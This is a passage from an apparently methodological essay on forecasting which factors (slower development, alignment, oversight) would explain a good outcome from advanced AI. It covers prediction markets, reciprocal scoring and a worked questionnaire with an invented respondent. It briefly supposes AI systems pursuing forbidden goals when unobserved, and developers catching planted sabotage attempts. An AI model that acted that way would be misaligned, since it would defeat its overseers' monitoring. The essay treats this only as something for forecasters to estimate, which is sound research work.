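Question JL30 in the same study is about what alignment research will have achieved. It would be settled partly by a 2030 survey of the leaders of six organizations, including Anthropic and Redwood Research. The leaders would estimate the percentage by which their organizations and independent researchers had reduced the chance that someone builds unaligned transformative AI before 2100. Progress would count as minimal if the median estimate was 10% or less and none of the six organizations had won an outstanding-paper prize at any of three leading machine-learning conferences.

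These leaders would be judging their own work. They might also interpret the question in different ways, since a fall in risk from 40% to 36% is a reduction of 10% or of four percentage points. One of the six, the Future of Humanity Institute, closed in 2024. Under the prize condition, a prize for a paper unrelated to alignment would be enough to rule out "minimal progress". An asker who uses a panel should include people with no stake in the answer, specify how to replace members, and ask for two probabilities, one with the research and one without it.

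### Stand-ins and earlier events

A prize can serve as an observable stand-in, an event that is easier to check than the factor itself. Questions about stand-ins have clear answers, but those answers may be weak evidence about the factor. Suppose a prize is 60% likely to be awarded if alignment methods will eventually work and 30% likely if they won't. Learning of the award would raise the probability for alignment given by the forecaster in the running example from 46% to 63%, which leaves a lot of doubt. The award also would not be evidence about whether a good outcome depended on alignment.

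A question can also settle on an opinion survey instead of the outcome itself. Manifold's market *The probability of "extremely bad outcomes e.g., human extinction" from AGI* will settle on whether the median answer in the next survey of AI experts exceeds 5%. Traders won't have to wait for AGI, but they are betting on researchers' opinions about it rather than on its effects.

Events that settle earlier also let forecasters build up a record and let the asker check whether they change their minds as they said they would. *Improving judgments of existential risk* warns that the questions most relevant to policy may take decades to settle rigorously, by which time it may be too late to act. McCaslin and colleagues suggest surveying their participants again once the questions about 2030 have settled. In the running example, someone who gave a good outcome an 88% chance if development slowed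 should answer about 88% after a slowdown, unless other news has changed their view. A different answer would cast doubt on the original conditional forecast long before anyone knew the final outcome.

The definition of an earlier event must not include part of the final outcome, a rule Molly recommends for choosing a tree's questions. For example, "Alignment works and no catastrophe follows" would seem highly informative about a good outcome only because it repeats part of that outcome.

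### What a market price can measure

Markets pay people for being right only after the question settles. lbiii's *Before 2100, will AI cause the human population to fall below 5000* (2024), a question on Metaculus, opened in August 2024 and should settle in July 2100. One copy of the page showed a forecast of 2%. In a real-money market at that price, someone certain that humanity would survive could pay 98 cents for a dollar in 2100. The same 98 cents, saved at 3% a year, would grow to more than $9, so they would have little reason to correct the price.

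With play money, traders give up less while they wait for a market to settle, but they also have less reason to be accurate. Manifold's *Conditional on the following events*, a market on human extinction from AI by 2100, uses events from the tree study. One copy of the page showed two traders. They put the chance of extinction at 45% if developers shut down a power-seeking AI system by 2050 and 13% if they don't. They also put it at 13% if revenue from deep learning keeps doubling every two years until 2030 and 5% if it doesn't. The overall probability has to lie between the two numbers in each pair, so it must be about 13%. That would mean the traders were nearly certain that revenue would keep doubling and that no such shutdown would happen. It is more likely that they set the prices carelessly than that they held those beliefs.

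A catastrophe can also prevent payment. In a comment on Manifold's *Before 2030 AI causes death of more than 5% of humans*, Yudkowsky appears to argue that most such disasters would kill everyone, so the market covers only the rarer ones that leave Manifold able to settle it. Suppose a trader puts the chance of the disaster at 10% and thinks that nine in ten such disasters would also end Manifold. The market then has a 1% chance of settling "yes" and a 90% chance of settling "no", so the trader's fair price is 1/91, or about 1.1%.

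Nobody can collect on a market that settles only if humanity goes extinct. Manifold's *If AI wipes out humanity, which organization(s) will be primarily responsible* resolves to the developer of the system "most causally responsible". This rule appears to allow only one winner, so the prices should total about 100%, but on one copy of the page they totalled 365%. The market's nine traders had no financial reason to bring them down.

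A market on the explanation for a *good* outcome largely avoids this problem, because it has to pay only in futures where people survive. But money may be worth more in some of those futures than in others. If aligned AI made everyone rich, for example, an extra dollar might matter half as much in futures where alignment had worked as in the others. The forecaster in the running example, who gives alignment 75%, would then price it at 0.75 × 0.5 / (0.75 × 0.5 + 0.25), or 60%, without any change in beliefs.

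### Conditional markets and the effect of a slowdown

An asker might try to measure the effect of a slowdown by running two markets, one on the chance of a good outcome if development slows and one on the chance if it doesn't. The asker would cancel the market whose condition turned out to be false. Along with the effect of the slowdown itself, the difference between the two prices would include the effects of anything that caused the slowdown and also affected the outcome in other ways.

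*Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a mask mandate during the COVID-19 pandemic. A forecaster may think that a mandate saves lives but is most likely if many people are dying. Such a forecaster would correctly predict more deaths with a mandate than without one.

The same could happen with AI. In a modified version of the running example, alignment is equally likely to be hard or easy, and governments slow development in 70% of the hard cases but only 10% of the easy ones. The table gives the chance of a good outcome.

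| | Alignment is hard | Alignment is easy | Conditional market price | If someone imposed this pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Development slows | 50% | 90% | 55% | 70% |
| Development does not slow | 20% | 80% | 65% | 50% |

A slowdown helps in both cases and would raise the chance of a good outcome by 20 percentage points on average, but the market prices make it look as if it would lower that chance by 10 points. The prices are accurate forecasts and would mislead only someone who used them to decide whether to slow development.

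One proposed fix is to make some decisions at random. If a government tossed a coin in 5% of cases and the market cancelled every trade in the other 95%, the two prices would be 70% and 50%, as they should be. Each trade would have only a one-in-twenty chance of counting, so the stakes would have to be twenty times as high to give traders the same incentive. If the market let all trades stand, the occasional coin toss would hardly help, and the prices would be 56% and 64%.

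Supporters of decision markets, including the economist Robin Hanson, have argued that better design can remove much of the bias, which arises when officials know something that traders don't. If officials published what they knew and announced the date of the decision in advance, traders would know before the decision whether alignment was hard. The prices just before the decision would be 50% and 20% if it was hard, or 90% and 80% if it was easy, and each pair would give the right effect. Critics reply that officials can't publish everything that influences them, so only a random choice can reliably remove the bias. Guaranteeing an unbiased price does require randomization, but no government is likely to decide at random whether to halt AI. Randomization is more practical for smaller choices, such as which of several equally promising safety projects to fund.

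### Forecasting another panel's answers

Karger and colleagues avoid the bias by asking about a policy that takes effect immediately, with everything else unchanged at first. Nobody can settle such a question if the policy never takes effect, so they use *reciprocal scoring*. The asker divides forecasters with good records into two groups, and each person tries to predict the other group's median. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* describes the accurate answer as a Schelling point, meaning an answer that people can agree on without talking to one another. Each group does best by looking for the truth if it expects the other group to do so.

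Other answers can be stable too. Karger and colleagues imagine three people who win a prize if they agree on how many deaths pandemics will cause over the next century. If all three answer zero, nobody gains by changing their answer. To rule this out, the researchers assume that at least one forecaster always works hard, that the others know this, and that everyone who works hard expects to reach the same answer. The last assumption is doubtful for AI risk, where well-informed people disagree widely.

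In the first experiment, 1,284 online participants forecast ten quantities that would be known within a month, such as COVID-19 cases and oil prices. The researchers offered one group prizes for accuracy and another group prizes for matching a panel of superforecasters. They awarded a third group's prizes at random. The first two groups were about equally accurate (median scores of −0.53 and −0.52, where lower is better), and both were more accurate than the third (−0.34). On a measure that used each person's whole range of estimates, the group rewarded for matching the panel did slightly worse than the group rewarded for accuracy.

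This is good evidence that people will work to match a well-informed panel. It is weaker evidence for questions that can't be settled, because the superforecasters on the panel were themselves competing to predict the real results. If two panels tried to explain a good outcome from AI, neither would be predicting results that could be checked.

The second experiment did ask about policies that might never happen. In August 2020, two separate teams of experienced forecasters estimated American deaths from COVID-19 under 11 policies and two bundles of policies. The teams ranked the effects on deaths in 2020 very similarly, with a correlation of 0.83. They expected one bundle, which included a mask mandate and a stay-at-home order, to save fewer lives than the combined total for its policies when estimated separately. Someone asking forecasters about AI could detect overlap between two safeguards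 the same way, by asking about each alone and then about both together.

Agreement didn't make the forecasts accurate. The median forecast for deaths in 2021 was about 110,000, but almost 317,000 people had died by the end of September. Seven of the 19 forecasters who completed a later survey admitted that they had sometimes reported something other than their exact beliefs, though the difference was small on average.

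The 2022 tournament used reciprocal scoring for its questions about dates after 2030. In a post written with Rose Hadshar, the Forecasting Research Institute reports that people who predicted others' answers well tended to give lower risk estimates. The median superforecaster gave a 0.38% chance that AI would cause extinction by 2100, while the median among the best-scoring fifth was 0.088%. For AI experts, the figures were 3% and 0.24%, though the 0.24% comes from only five people.

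Superforecasters were better than experts at predicting other superforecasters' answers, but the two groups were about equally good at predicting experts' answers, so this result gives little reason to trust the lower figures more. The institute suggests that superforecasters may have had an advantage because they are a small social group who often discuss forecasts. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that people who were strongly concerned about AI overestimated other people's long-range forecasts of the risk. Someone who was right about the danger but wrongly expected others to agree would therefore score badly.

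Two panels' answers to a question about causes may also match only because the panels interpreted the question the same way. If asked how much alignment "contributed", both may choose the most obvious interpretation without considering what would have happened otherwise. A but-for question that gives both panels the same alternative to consider would make this less likely.

### Testing the questions on averted disasters

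An asker can test the wording on disasters that people have already avoided. The best cases have several overlapping explanations and some independent evidence about what would have happened otherwise. The protection of the ozone layer is one. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 restricted the chemicals that destroy ozone, while companies developed substitutes, and scientists can simulate the atmosphere as it would have been if emissions had kept growing. The repair of computers before the year 2000 is another. Some countries that spent little on repairs also had few failures, which is evidence that the repairs were less necessary than they seemed, although those countries may have relied less on computers or benefited from repairs made elsewhere.

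The asker could give one group a list of mutually exclusive explanations, another group separate yes/no questions, and a third but-for questions with the alternative spelled out. Comparing the groups would show how much the format affects the answers. Comparing the but-for answers with the independent evidence would show whether people can estimate such effects. Participants who know the history may just repeat it, so the asker should use less familiar cases or remove identifying details.

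Karger and colleagues similarly compared their forecasters' COVID-19 rankings with later research. The forecasters had expected little from a ban on gatherings of more than 50 people, and a study of 114 regions in Europe also found that restrictions on large gatherings were among the least effective measures. The forecasters had ranked a three-week stay-at-home order as the best single policy, but several studies found only weak evidence for such orders. Karger and colleagues point out that the order in their question was stricter than many real ones, so the disagreement doesn't prove the forecasters wrong. A test on averted disasters would face the same difficulty unless the alternative in the question matched the one in the evidence. The test should also include cases where the precautions made little difference, because otherwise people who always credit the precautions would score well.

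## A questionnaire worked from start to finish

The questionnaire below asks about advanced AI, but the same wording would work for a trial run on the ozone layer if the definitions were changed. It comes in three versions, which take two minutes, twenty minutes and two hours.

### Before anyone answers

The asker first defines the good outcome and its date. Respondents might see this text:

> Suppose that by the end of 2040 AI systems can do any computer-based job as well as the best human professionals. The outcome is *good* if, at the end of 2050, (a) AI has not been a necessary part of any disaster that killed more than one person in ten, and (b) people can still switch off or replace the AI systems that governments and armies use.

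Next, the asker writes down the decision that the answers will inform. That decision determines which of the numbered questions in the next part matters most.

| Decision | What the answers must show | Main question |
|---|---|---|
| Whether to defend something that exists, such as a slowdown | What losing it would cost | 4 |
| Whether to pay for more of something | What securing it would add | 4, with "succeeds" for "fails" |
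| How to describe what forecasters expect | How often the factor holds in good futures | 3 |
| How to divide a prize | Shares that sum to 100% | 1, 4 and 5 |

The asker then chooses three to five factors, because long lists demand finer judgments than people can make. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) examined a safety argument with seven parts, all of which had to hold. To be 95% confident in the whole argument, a reader had to be about 99.3% confident in each part. Few people can tell such levels apart. In *Expert Knowledge Elicitation*, O'Hagan (2019) asked people on a training course for an upper limit on the time to drive to Heathrow airport. Their first answers averaged about 90 minutes whether they were asked to be 95% sure of the limit or "almost sure", though this was a single small sample.

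Each factor needs a test for whether it held and a reason why it might fail.

| Factor | It holds if, by the end of 2040 … | It fails because … |
|---|---|---|
| Slower development | the leading American and Chinese developers have each delayed their most capable systems by at least twelve months in total | a trade dispute ends every agreement to delay |
| Alignment | most members of a named panel judge that the leading systems do not pursue goals their makers have forbidden, even when unobserved | a hidden flaw in a standard training method spoils the results |
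| Oversight | outside testers plant attempts at sabotage without warning, and the leading developers stop at least nine in ten | a fault in widely used monitoring software goes unnoticed |

The oversight test uses planted sabotage attempts so that it still works if the AI systems never attempt any themselves. When McCaslin and colleagues wrote their questions, they looked for cases in which a draft test would give a wrong "yes" or "no". For example, a test that counted announcements of a slowdown would give a wrong "yes" if every company ignored the announcement.

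### The questions

1. "How likely is a good outcome? Please give one number. A rough one will do."
2. "How likely is it that [factor] will hold?"
3. "Suppose the outcome is good. How likely is it that [factor] held?"
4. "Go back to all the futures you consider possible, good and bad. In each one, [reason], so [factor] fails. Earlier events stay the same, and later ones may change. If [factor] was going to fail anyway, nothing changes. How likely is a good outcome now?"
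5. "Now suppose that [first factor] and [second factor] both fail in this way. How likely is a good outcome?" (The asker repeats this for the other pairs, then for all the factors together.)
6. "Could [factor] ever turn a good outcome into a bad one? If so, how, and in about how many futures out of 100?"
7. "Here is every combination of the factors holding and failing. How likely is each one? Your answers should total 100%."
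8. "Suppose you learn that this combination is the one that happened. How likely is a good outcome?" (The asker repeats this for every combination.)
9. "When you imagined [factor] failing, what did you picture happening instead?"

Respondents should answer question 1 before they see the list of factors. Some will resist giving a number, and others will answer a different question, such as how likely a good outcome is if nobody does anything more about safety. McCaslin and colleagues advise interviewers to say that the number is provisional, but to insist on a single figure that takes everything into account.

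Half the respondents should see the factors in reverse order, because an early question can influence later answers. O'Hagan asked roughly 180 course participants how likely it was that more than 8 million people in England and Wales were Muslim, and how likely that more than 2 million were. A random half got the 8 million question first, and on average they gave higher probabilities for both questions than the other half did.

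### Three lengths

The two-minute version replaces all nine questions with these two:

> Suppose the outcome is good. Which of these was the main reason, meaning the one whose failure would most probably have made the outcome bad? Choose one: slower development; alignment; oversight; something else (say what); nothing, because things would have gone well anyway. Then tick any others without which the outcome would probably have been bad.

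The twenty-minute version uses questions 1 to 6 and question 9. The two-hour version uses all nine and adds a discussion.

| Version | Numbers needed for three factors | What it can recover | What it cannot recover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two minutes | none | How many respondents choose each factor, and which factors they tick together | Any one person's probabilities, or the cases in which either of two factors was enough |
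| Twenty minutes | 14 | How often each factor was present and how often it was needed, and a division of credit | How likely each combination is, or what an exclusive list would show under another tie rule |
| Two hours | 30 | All of that, plus the full combination table | Which safeguard did the work when both were enough, unless the comments describe how |

A forecaster who gives 14 numbers in 20 minutes has little more than a minute for each, about the pace of the tree study's quick first screen. With five factors, questions 1 to 4 alone take 16 numbers, so the asker has time for only two or three pairs. Those answers aren't enough to divide credit among all five factors, which would take 32 numbers.

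The two-hour version suits three factors. A fourth would raise the count from 30 to 56, too many for a session that includes a discussion. For their combination table, McCaslin and colleagues gave each respondent a form showing that person's earlier answers about the single events. The combinations came in blocks, in random order, and respondents could also revise their earlier answers at the end.

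### One respondent in twenty minutes

Nadia and her numbers are invented. She puts the chance of a good outcome at 60% and answers questions 2 to 4 as follows.

| Question | Slower development | Alignment | Oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2. Will it hold? | 40% | 55% | 65% |
| 3. Did it hold, given a good outcome? | 50% | 75% | 80% |
| 4. Chance of a good outcome if it fails | 45% | 10% | 50% |

A spreadsheet can now run two checks on each factor:

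- The answer to question 1 multiplied by the answer to question 3 must not exceed the answer to question 2. For alignment, 60% × 75% is 45%, which is below 55%.
- The answer to question 4 must be at least question 1 × (100% − question 3), because a good future in which the factor failed anyway stays good. For alignment that is 60% × 25%, or 15%.

Nadia's 10% for alignment fails the second check. If it were right, a good outcome would have needed alignment more often than alignment was there. The asker sends her this message:

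> You said that alignment held in 75% of good futures, so in the other 25% the outcome was good without it. Your answer to question 4 doesn't allow for that many of those futures. Please change whichever answer looks wrong to you.

The message doesn't mention 15%, the lowest figure that would pass, because Nadia might just enter it. She realizes that she had pictured oversight failing along with alignment, and she changes the 10% to 30%. An answer of 20% would have passed the check even if she had made the same mistake, so the check finds only impossible answers. If a second attempt also fails, the asker should contact the respondent, as the tree study's researchers did.

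She then answers question 5, putting the chance of a good outcome at 10% if alignment and oversight both fail, 25% if slower development and alignment fail, 35% if slower development and oversight fail, and 10% if all three fail. The last check is that an extra failure should never raise the chance of a good outcome, unless the respondent says in question 6 that a factor can do harm. Nadia says that none of the factors can, and her answers pass.

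Her results can now go into the report in three forms.

| Form | Slower development | Alignment | Oversight | None of the three | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present in a good outcome | 50% | 75% | 80% | – | 205% |
| But-for cause of a good outcome | 25% | 50% | 17% | – | 92% |
| Shared credit (Shapley value) | 14% | 47% | 22% | 17% | 100% |

The first row repeats her answers to question 3. The second row shows each factor's attributable fraction, which for alignment is (60 − 30) / 60, or 50%. Alignment's fraction would have been 83% if she had kept her first answer. If she had said in question 6 that a slowdown would spoil 3 futures in 100, the asker would have added those 3 points to the numerator, and the fraction for slower development would have been (60 − 45 + 3) / 60, or 30%.

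The third row averages what each factor adds over the six possible orders, starting with all three failing. Alignment adds 25 points if it comes first, 40 if only slower development comes before it, 20 if only oversight does, and 30 if it comes last. It comes first in two orders and last in two, so its average is (2 × 25 + 40 + 20 + 2 × 30) / 6, or 28.3 points, which is 47% of 60. The 17% for "none of the three" is the 10% chance that things go well even if every factor fails, divided by the same 60%.

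Each row ranks the factors differently. Oversight is most often present but least often needed. Slower development ranks last for presence and credit but second for need, because in some of Nadia's futures the safeguards work only with the extra time. In the two-minute version, she would have chosen alignment and ticked nothing else, because a good outcome needed each of the other two less than half the time.

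When the decision is about a slowdown, question 4 also avoids the bias that distorted the conditional markets in the last section. Nadia's answers to questions 1 to 3 imply that a good outcome has a 75% chance with a slowdown and a 50% chance without one, a gap of 25 points. Her answer to question 4 implies that if the slowdown failed in the futures that would have had one, their chance of a good outcome would drop by about 37 points, from 75% to about 38%. The drop is larger than the gap because she expects slowdowns mainly in the more dangerous futures.

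### Private answers before discussion

Panel members should also answer alone first, as Nadia did. Minson, Mueller and Larrick found in *The Contingent Wisdom of Dyads* that discussion greatly harmed the accuracy of joint estimates when people had not first made their own, because they considered a narrower range of answers.

The main published protocols for questioning experts all start with private answers. In the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate), which Murray and colleagues used for their cyberattack models, experts answer privately again after a discussion, and the organizers average those answers. Delphi panelists also revise their answers, but usually without meeting. In SHELF, the Sheffield protocol, experts answer privately and then meet to agree on what a "rational impartial observer" would believe after hearing them all.

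Second answers tend to be more accurate than first ones. In *Predicting and reasoning about replicability using structured groups*, Wintle, Smith and colleagues (2023) had 25 people use IDEA to judge whether 25 published findings had held up when other researchers repeated the studies. After discussion, 254 judgments improved, 121 got worse and 250 stayed the same. In *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018) ran the protocol by email to forecast conditions on the Great Barrier Reef, and 36 of the 44 people who changed their best estimates became more accurate. But neither study had a group that revised without discussion, so a second look alone may explain part of the gain.

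Discussion may also do little for a panel's average. Minson and colleagues found that on scales with natural limits, which would include probabilities, discussion after private answers was only about as accurate as averaging those answers. For a questionnaire about causes, discussion is more useful for exposing different readings of the questions. Two of the 14 reef questions were ambiguous, even though the agencies that collected the data had reviewed the wording. The person leading the discussion should begin by asking "What did each of you take 'fails' to mean?" and only then ask people near the top and the bottom of the range to explain what they pictured.

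A two-hour session could run like this:

| Minutes | Activity |
|---|---|
| 0–15 | Read the definitions and do a practice question about something other than AI |
| 15–60 | Answer all nine questions privately |
| 60–70 | Respond to any failed checks |
| 70–100 | See everyone's anonymous answers and discuss the wording, then the two or three widest disagreements |
| 100–120 | Answer again privately and add comments |

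The practice question is worth the time. According to O'Hagan, the European Food Safety Authority's first attempt at a Delphi exercise with probabilities failed, and the answers showed that experts had either not read or not understood the emailed instructions. The groups that Wintle and colleagues studied spent about 15 minutes discussing each finding, so the discussion can't cover every row.

Six to nine people are probably enough. In the reef study, groups of five to nine did as well as all 58 remaining participants combined, but about a quarter of the original participants had dropped out, so Hemming and colleagues recommend recruiting 10 to 12. O'Hagan considers the discussion leader's expertise as important as the experts' own, but according to the website of SHELF, which he helped to develop, an untrained person who follows its documents carefully should manage competently.

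Nobody knows which protocol produces the most accurate answers, because researchers have not compared them using enough real experts. O'Hagan adds that there is essentially no research on which judgments about two uncertain quantities people make most reliably. Questions 5, 7 and 8 ask about several factors at once, so there is less evidence to support them than the other questions. On these three, the asker should stop after the second round of private answers and not press the panel to agree.

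### A checklist for someone else's survey

- Could two people who knew everything that had happened still disagree about whether the outcome was good?
- Does the question ask whether a factor held, whether the outcome needed it, or how much credit it deserves? If the wording could mean any of these, no statistic can separate them afterwards.
- If the answers had to total 100%, where did respondents put a future that fitted two options?
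- If they did not have to total 100%, did the authors add, multiply or rescale them anyway?
- Does each "without this factor" question say what would happen instead?
- Could respondents answer "something else" or "it would have gone well anyway", and explain what they meant?
- Did respondents give an overall probability before they saw the list of factors?
- Did the authors vary the list or its order between groups, and report the difference?
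- Did respondents answer privately before they saw anyone else's answers?
- Did anyone check for impossible answers, and how many did respondents change?
- How many people did the authors invite, how many replied, and how many dropped out before the final round?
- Can readers get each person's answers, or only medians?
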